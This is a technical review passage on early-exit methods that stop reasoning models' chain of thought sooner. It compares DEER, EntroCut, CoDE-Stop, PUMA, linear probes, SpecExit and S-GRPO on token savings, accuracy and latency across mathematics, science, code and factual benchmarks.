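On five benchmarks, DEER cut Qwen3-14B's output by 43% on average, while accuracy rose from 82.8% to 83.7%. The largest accuracy gain, 5 points, was for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but its baseline with full reasoning was suspiciously low. The model scored 23.7% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, whereas other studies report about 50%. Unfinished traces or answers that the grading program couldn't parse may have lowered the baseline, so much of the gain probably doesn't come from avoiding overthinking.

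EntroCut replaces confidence with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

*EntroCut* (Yan, Liu and Wang, 2026) inserts the end-of-thinking token and the words "So the final answer is" at each "wait", then averages the entropy of the next few tokens. It stops the reasoning if the average is below a threshold of 0.15 to 0.225, depending on the model and dataset. For comparison, a token with two candidates at probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 has an entropy of about 0.10, and one with candidates at 0.7 and 0.3 has about 0.61.

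The entropy signal itself seems to contribute little on hard questions. On AIME 2025, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 38.1% of the time with EntroCut and 37.0% when every trace stopped at a fixed length, with almost the same number of tokens. The 1.5B model benefited more, as its accuracy was 1.9 points higher with EntroCut than with the fixed length, and it used 7% fewer tokens.

Other controllers compare several trial answers. The method in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) prompts the model for an answer after each step and stops when consecutive answers agree. Dynasor prompts at fixed intervals and stops after three matching answers. The possible savings depend on how early the answer settles. In the convergence study, answers to general-knowledge questions usually settled almost at once. Answers typically settled about 80% of the way through the reasoning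 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and about 90% on GPQA and AIME.

Trial answers can also agree before the model reaches its final answer. Mo and colleagues found 736 traces where three trial answers in a row agreed on something other than the model's eventual answer, and 620 of those traces (84%) ended with the correct answer. That figure may partly reflect the models' overall accuracy, but a controller that stopped at the first agreement would still have missed the correct answer in most of these traces. In the first tenth of a trace, two differently worded requests for a trial answer produced different answers 54% of the time, so early trial answers depend heavily on the wording of the request.

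CoDE-Stop tries to recognise hopeless traces as well as finished ones. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, found that Qwen3-4B's right traces on AIME averaged 12,000 tokens and its wrong ones more than 25,000. DEER lets most of those wrong traces run on because confidence never gets high enough. CoDE-Stop therefore adds a second reason to stop. If cᵢ is the confidence at check i, then 2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ is what the confidence would be at the next check if the latest change repeated itself. A check counts as unstable if this projection is below 0.55. The score at check k adds up the unstable checks so far, with more weight on early ones:

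D = Σ over unstable checks i of [1 + log(Tₖ/Tᵢ)]

Here Tᵢ is the token position of check i. Suppose the confidences are 0.60, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.40 at tokens 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000. The projections for the second, third and fourth checks are 0.40, 0.90 and 0.10, so the second and fourth checks are unstable. With natural logarithms, D = (1 + log 2) + 1 = 2.69. The controller stops when either the confidence or D reaches its threshold.

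Hosseini and colleagues report using 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full reasoning, counting the tokens in the trial answers. However, they adjust the threshold for D to each benchmark's average trace length. If a controller received a mixture of questions, the right length to use would be unknown.

PUMA, the method in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, checks the reasoning for repetition. A separate model with 0.6 billion parameters turns each step into a vector, which is compared with the previous step's. PUMA prompts the reasoning model for a trial answer only if the two vectors are similar enough. It then stops the reasoning only if the reasoning model is at least 98% confident and gives the same answer, with little loss of confidence, at the next repeated step. A fallback ends long traces that keep repeating. Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA saved 26.2% of all tokens with no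 loss of accuracy on average.

### How many tokens the checks add

| Method | Signal | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | hidden state | one weighted sum, no tokens |
| DEER | confidence in a trial answer | a short answer |
| EntroCut | entropy | a few tokens |
| CoDE-Stop | confidence over time | a short answer |
| Answer Convergence, Dynasor | agreement | an answer after every step or fixed interval |
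| PUMA | repetition, then confidence and agreement | a vector for every step, and an answer at repeated steps |

For mathematics, the extra text can be negligible. Yan and colleagues counted 17 to 60 additional tokens per question for DEER and 50 to 124 for EntroCut, while the traces ran to thousands of tokens. But the number of extra tokens grows quickly if the model writes a long reply when asked for a trial answer. In the PUMA experiments, DEER used about four times as many tokens as full reasoning for one 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond, and Dynasor used about three times as many for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on programming problems.

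Prompting the model for trial answers less often helps. When the PUMA researchers removed the repetition test, so that the controller prompted the model at every step, the number of trial answers rose to 3.3 times as many. Accuracy also fell from 60.2% to 56.1%, because the extra checks gave the controller more chances to stop too soon.

### Ten methods on the same traces

Nguyen and colleagues compared ten early-exit methods by replay on five reasoning models (Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, R1-Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b at high effort) and eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks cover mathematics and science, one covers programming (LiveCodeBench), and two test factual accuracy (TruthfulQA and HaluEval).

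For each question, the model wrote one trace of up to 32,000 tokens, and every method received the same text in the same order. Methods that needed a trial answer at the same point shared one. When a method triggered a stop, the model wrote a new final answer from the shortened trace. This makes the comparison much fairer than separate runs, where one method could get better traces by chance. The token counts include all trial answers.

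Nguyen and colleagues also computed a hindsight oracle. They made the model answer at a set of fixed token budgets, then used the answer key to pick the smallest budget that gave a correct answer. The oracle provides a reference for accuracy and token use.

The oracle's accuracy is partly luck, because it counts a question as solved if any of several sampled answers is right. If a model guessed independently on a yes-or-no question at each of six budgets, the oracle would count the question as solved 98% of the time. Answers from the same trace aren't independent, so the effect will be smaller in practice, but it is still likely to be substantial on HaluEval, where every question has two possible answers.

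### An efficiency score

To combine accuracy and cost, Nguyen and colleagues define Target-Integrated Token Efficiency (TITE). Write a₀ for the accuracy with no reasoning, a_H for the oracle's accuracy and a for the method's accuracy. Let C_H and C be the average numbers of tokens used by the oracle and the method. Up to a small rounding error,

G = (a − a₀)/(a_H − a₀), limited to the range 0 to 1

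E = C_H/C, limited to at most 1

TITE = G × E

G is the share of the possible accuracy gain that the method achieves, and E compares the computation it uses with the oracle's. The numbers below are invented, with accuracy set at 40% without reasoning.

| | Accuracy | Tokens | G | E | TITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 90% | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full reasoning | 80% | 8,000 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
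| Cautious controller | 80% | 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Hasty controller | 65% | 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The cautious controller saves 37.5% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy, yet its TITE score is lower than that of a controller that loses 15 points of accuracy. Most developers would prefer the cautious one. TITE shows how far a method is from the oracle, but a high score doesn't mean the method is safe to use.

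### Results in mathematics and science

On the mathematics and science benchmarks, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy was 82.4% with full reasoning, 89.4% with the oracle, and 38.1% with direct answers without reasoning. The last column of the table shows each method's change in accuracy from full reasoning, averaged over all five models and calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Method | Accuracy, gpt-oss-20b | TITE, gpt-oss-20b | Average change, five models |
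|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical early stopping | 82.4% | 0.191 | +0.4 points |
| PUMA | 79.9% | 0.278 | −5.4 |
| EntroCut | 77.3% | 0.380 | −5.8 |
| DEER | 77.3% | 0.381 | −6.0 |
| Answer Convergence | 74.1% | 0.289 | −7.7 |
| Dynasor | 70.9% | 0.286 | −15.5 |
| DTSR-1 | 70.4% | 0.281 | −18.2 |
| Thought Calibration | 66.1% | 0.216 | −25.0 |
| CoDE-Stop | 60.1% | 0.254 | −19.8 |
| TERMINATOR | 45.0% | 0.089 | −30.9 |

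DTSR-1 is a version of the method in *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which asks the model whether its reasoning so far is sufficient. Statistical early stopping behaved almost like full reasoning, so it was about as accurate but saved few tokens.

TERMINATOR, which uses a large trained predictor, and Thought Calibration, which uses linear probes, lost the most accuracy on average. Both sometimes did worse than answering without reasoning. TERMINATOR scored 28.6% on R1-Qwen3-8B, compared with 29.7% for answering without reasoning, and Thought Calibration scored 30.8% on Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 46.9%.

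Dividing G by TITE gives a method's token use as a multiple of the oracle's, though only roughly, because the published scores are averages over benchmarks. For gpt-oss-20b, statistical early stopping used about 4.5 times the oracle's tokens, Thought Calibration 2.5 times and DEER 2 times. DEER therefore probably both used fewer tokens and was more accurate than Thought Calibration here, even counting the tokens in its trial answers.

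Results for the same method differ greatly between studies. In the PUMA experiments, stopping when consecutive answers agreed lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy from 58.0% to 35.1%, but the same general method lost an average of 7.7 points in the audit. CoDE-Stop lost far more accuracy in the audit than in its developers' own tests. Thresholds, prompts and the spacing of checks can apparently matter as much as the signal used to decide when to stop, so one comparison can't establish a general ranking of methods.

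### Code and factual questions

The best result for linear probes is on LiveCodeBench, where Thought Calibration with Gemma 4 E4B had a TITE of 0.468, the highest for any method and model. Its accuracy was 38.7%, compared with 41.5% for full reasoning. Its token use, calculated from the scores, was about half that of statistical early stopping. The probes had been trained only on mathematics, so the result is fairly encouraging for transfer to coding.

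With Thought Calibration, accuracy on code fell by 5.2 points for gpt-oss-20b, 8.7 for R1-Qwen3-8B, 10.1 for Qwen3.5-4B and 14.2 for Qwen3.5-9B. The 14.2-point loss removed most of the benefit of reasoning for Qwen3.5-9B, whose direct answers were only 17.4 points less accurate than full reasoning.

Trial answers work badly for programming. A complete answer averages about 600 tokens, so Nguyen and colleagues left out the methods that compare full answers. The other methods use a shorter piece of the answer, but a program often opens with standard lines that the model can write confidently before it has solved the problem. DEER kept most of the accuracy of full reasoning, and with gpt-oss-20b it was slightly more accurate (52.8% compared with 51.0%). But its TITE with that model was only 0.074, because it saved few tokens compared with the oracle.

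On the factual benchmarks, full reasoning was only 3 to 8 points more accurate than direct answers, depending on the model. Early exit often reduced accuracy by more than that. With Qwen3.5-4B, direct answers were right 52.4% of the time, compared with 46.5% for DEER, 45.9% for EntroCut and 49.2% for Thought Calibration. Thought Calibration had the highest TITE for this model, 0.044, but every score was close to zero, so the ranking means little. For questions like these, a developer could save far more tokens by turning reasoning off than by trying to stop it at the right moment.

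### Right answers lost by continuing

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often a right answer becomes wrong as the trace continues. They took cases where one method stopped at a right answer and another stopped later on the same trace, and calculated how often the later answer was wrong.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | R1-Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| MATH-500 | 3.6% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
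| GPQA-Diamond | 13.3% | 17.3% | 19.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.7% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| HaluEval | 6.6% | 20.6% | 3.1% |

These figures overstate the harm from continuing, because a model that samples its answers can give a right one and then a wrong one from the same text. To allow for this, Nguyen and colleagues stopped some traces at random positions and sampled eight answers at each. Eight samples still give a noisy estimate, with a standard error of about 18 points if the true chance of a right answer is 50%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compared the observed drops with those expected if the true chance never fell as the reasoning went on.

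The drops exceeded what noise could explain by only 1.2 percentage points on average, and by at most 3.6 points, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. Some traces do get worse, so a method shouldn't assume that more reasoning never makes an answer worse. But the effect is too small for early exit to improve accuracy much by avoiding it.

Stopping too soon was the more common failure, especially for TERMINATOR, Thought Calibration, Dynasor and CoDE-Stop. Methods also often failed on traces that reached a right answer, then abandoned it for good, or that switched between right and wrong answers at least ten times, but these traces were rarer and accounted for fewer failures. Better detection of unfinished reasoning would therefore help these methods most.

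### Reasoning after the stop

Models sometimes keep reasoning after the end-of-thinking token. Nguyen and colleagues searched the final answers for thinking markers and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". Almost none of gpt-oss-20b's answers contained them, but Qwen3.5-4B's did after nearly half of the early stops, and they remained common at later ones. The search will produce some false alarms, since "actually" can appear in an ordinary explanation, but the difference between the models is too large to dismiss.

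Reasoning that continues after the stop reduces the savings, but it can also let the model reach the correct answer when the stop came too early. EntroCut relies on this. When Yan and colleagues forced R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to answer immediately after the stop, its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 38.1% to 17.2%, while its token use fell by 29%. In their audit, Nguyen and colleagues limited final answers to 2,048 tokens. A model that resumed a long derivation could have hit that limit and been marked wrong, so the audit may understate the accuracy of methods that depend on further reasoning.

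### Weaker explanations

Stopping early can also leave a right answer without enough reasoning to support it. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, score how well each shortened trace justified its answer, from 10 to 100. For gpt-oss-20b's right answers on GPQA-Diamond, full reasoning scored 85.2, DEER 66.3 and TERMINATOR 25.3. The losses were much smaller for Qwen3.5-4B, where DEER scored 90.3 and full reasoning 93.9. On TruthfulQA, every method they scored lost at least 9.8 points for every model.

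Shortening a trace doesn't necessarily make it a worse explanation. In the PUMA study, GPT-5.4-thinking scored PUMA's traces slightly higher than full traces for justification (54.8 against 51.8) but lower for completeness (64.8 against 67.6). PUMA stops the reasoning once it repeats itself, so it tends to remove repeated checks rather than the derivation. These differences don't matter if nobody reads the trace, but a person or program using it to check the answer would have less information. A judge model's scores also can't show whether the visible text matches the computation that produced the answer.

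### What the audit leaves open for probes

The audit is weaker evidence against probes than its averages suggest. Nguyen and colleagues retrained both TERMINATOR and Thought Calibration on problems from MATH and past AIME competitions, using their own method of labelling stopping points. Their tests on science, programming and factual questions therefore measured how well the two methods transferred from mathematics. TERMINATOR's developers had also trained it on programming and science, and it lost far less accuracy in their tests.

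Transfer can't easily explain the whole loss, though. Suppose the five mathematics and science benchmarks count equally, and full reasoning scores at most 80% on each of the two science sets. If TERMINATOR had matched gpt-oss-20b's full reasoning in mathematics and missed every science question, it would still have averaged at least 50%, but it averaged 45%. The retrained predictor or its threshold must therefore have been poor in mathematics too, at least for that model.

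The audit also tested few kinds of probe. Of its ten methods, only Thought Calibration, which uses a ten-step average, was based on linear probes. The audit did not include LYNX, OS-Pruner, or a threshold on a correctness probe's latest score, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A fair test of probes against DEER would train the probes on a mixture of subjects and set each method's threshold on separate questions, so that every method lost the same small amount of accuracy. Nobody has published that comparison for a plain linear probe.

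The comparison of all ten methods is also limited because Nguyen and colleagues counted tokens, not time, and assumed that storing and reusing the model's earlier calculations adds no overhead. Their results therefore omit the delay from pausing a trace to generate a trial answer and the time a large predictor such as TERMINATOR takes at each token.

### From fewer tokens to less time

SpecExit avoids separate checks by building the stopping signal into a system that already speeds up generation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one by one. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SpecExit*, add three outputs to the draft model's final linear layer:

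- **Confidence:** how sure the model is of the tokens it is generating.
- **Progress:** how far the reasoning has advanced, from 0 to 1.
- **Remaining length:** how many more reasoning tokens the model needs.

To label the training traces, the researchers cut each one off at every paragraph break in turn and found the earliest cutoff where the model gave the same answer as after full reasoning. SpecExit therefore learns something close to answer commitment. During use, it smooths the three signals and stops reasoning at a paragraph break only if all three pass their thresholds. The researchers compared it with EAGLE3, a speculative decoding method without early exit.

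| Model and benchmark | Change in tokens | Change in time | Accuracy, EAGLE3 | Accuracy, SpecExit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −54% | −46% | 94.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | −28% | −7% | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | −10% | +10% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | −22% | −35% | 67.7% | 68.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | −66% | −59% | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | −68% | −41% | 80.8% | 80.6% |
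| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME | −68% | −23% | 30.0% | 36.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPQA-Diamond | −22% | −27% | 43.9% | 46.0% |

The paper's headline figures, 66% fewer tokens and a 2.5-fold speedup, match the result for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K. The savings were smaller in most other cases, and on AIME with Qwen3-4B, SpecExit was slower than EAGLE3. When a server processes questions in a batch, the batch finishes only when the longest trace does, so shortening the others may hardly reduce the total time. This could explain why time fell less than token use on AIME.

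The accuracy figures are noisy. Speculative decoding shouldn't change answer quality, yet R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 49.9% on a set of school science questions with ordinary generation and 59.2% with EAGLE3. Differences of a few points between EAGLE3 and SpecExit are therefore hard to interpret.

A method that cuts tokens can still take longer to run. In the same tests, DEER cut Qwen3-4B's tokens on GSM8K by 32% but took 48% longer than full reasoning, and it was slower in five of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. DEER's design includes a way to generate the trial answer while the reasoning continues, which could hide some of this delay. PUMA, which uses fewer trial answers, was 1.40 times as fast as full reasoning for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 1.28 times as fast for the 14B version. DEER was slower than full reasoning on both models.

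A linear probe adds almost no arithmetic. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly two million multiplications for every one that a probe on 4,096 numbers needs. The serving software is the difficult part, because it has to pass hidden states to the controller during generation and let the controller insert a token into one trace without delaying the others. SpecExit works with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and *AngelSlim* (2026) includes it in a toolkit for running large models more efficiently. Developers who already use speculative decoding therefore have a practical way to add a hidden-state signal.

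### Who can run a probe

The company that runs a closed model can use a probe on it, but outside developers usually can't read the hidden states and have to use a different signal.

DEER and EntroCut need the probabilities of possible tokens and the ability to add text to an unfinished trace. Methods based on agreement need only the ability to add text. If a service hides the trace and doesn't let the user interrupt it, none of these controllers will work, but the user can still route each question to a suitable model or effort setting before the reasoning begins.

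### Training the model to stop

A company that controls a model's training could do without a controller by teaching the model to stop sooner. *S-GRPO* (Dai, Yang and Si, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning. For each training question, the model writes one full trace. The method cuts this trace at several random points and, at each cut, tells the model to stop thinking and answer. It then ranks all the answers from shortest trace to longest. The first right answer earns 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on, while wrong answers earn 0.

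Suppose the model's answer is wrong after the first cut but correct after two later cuts and after the full trace. The rewards are 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, with an average of 0.44. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. It therefore strongly reinforces the first correct answer (+0.56) but penalizes the full trace (−0.19), even though its answer is also correct.

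In the paper's table, four models trained with S-GRPO used 40% to 61% fewer tokens, and their accuracy rose by 0.7 to 6.1 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning explains most of the largest accuracy gain. The same kind of training without a reward for stopping early raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy by 6.0 points but didn't shorten its traces. For Qwen3-8B, S-GRPO and DEER both saved about 40% of tokens, but S-GRPO was 1.6 points more accurate and needed no checks during generation.

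Training a model on a controller's decisions can also work. The PUMA researchers trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on PUMA's stopping points. The best version saved 34.9% of tokens at 67.0% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 24.3% at 66.2% for PUMA as a controller. Training on exits at fixed intervals instead gave 63.2% accuracy, so the choice of stopping points matters.

Such training should leave fewer tokens for a controller to remove. Suppose a trace has 5,000 tokens, 2,500 of them after the model commits to an answer. If training removes 2,000 of those 2,500, the trace has 3,000 tokens and a controller can cut at most 500, so its largest possible saving drops from 50% to 17%. A developer would also have to retest the probe, as after any model update.

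No published test of a controller on the S-GRPO models shows how much redundancy remains in practice. Hosseini and colleagues found that CoDE-Stop often saved additional tokens even when the prompt asked for very short reasoning, but a prompt may leave more redundancy than training does. OS-Pruner greatly reduced the AIME accuracy of DRPO-7B, a model already trained to write shorter traces, so much of the reasoning it removed was still useful.

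The audit has some indirect evidence from newer models. On mathematics and science, statistical early stopping, which changes the traces very little, used roughly 4.5 to 5.6 times the oracle's tokens on four of the models, but only about 1.8 times on Gemma 4 E4B. No other method gained much on Gemma. The highest TITE was 0.406, compared with 0.403 for statistical early stopping. Gemma's training may not be the reason its traces are closer to the oracle's length, but a controller can improve little on a model that already stops near the right place.
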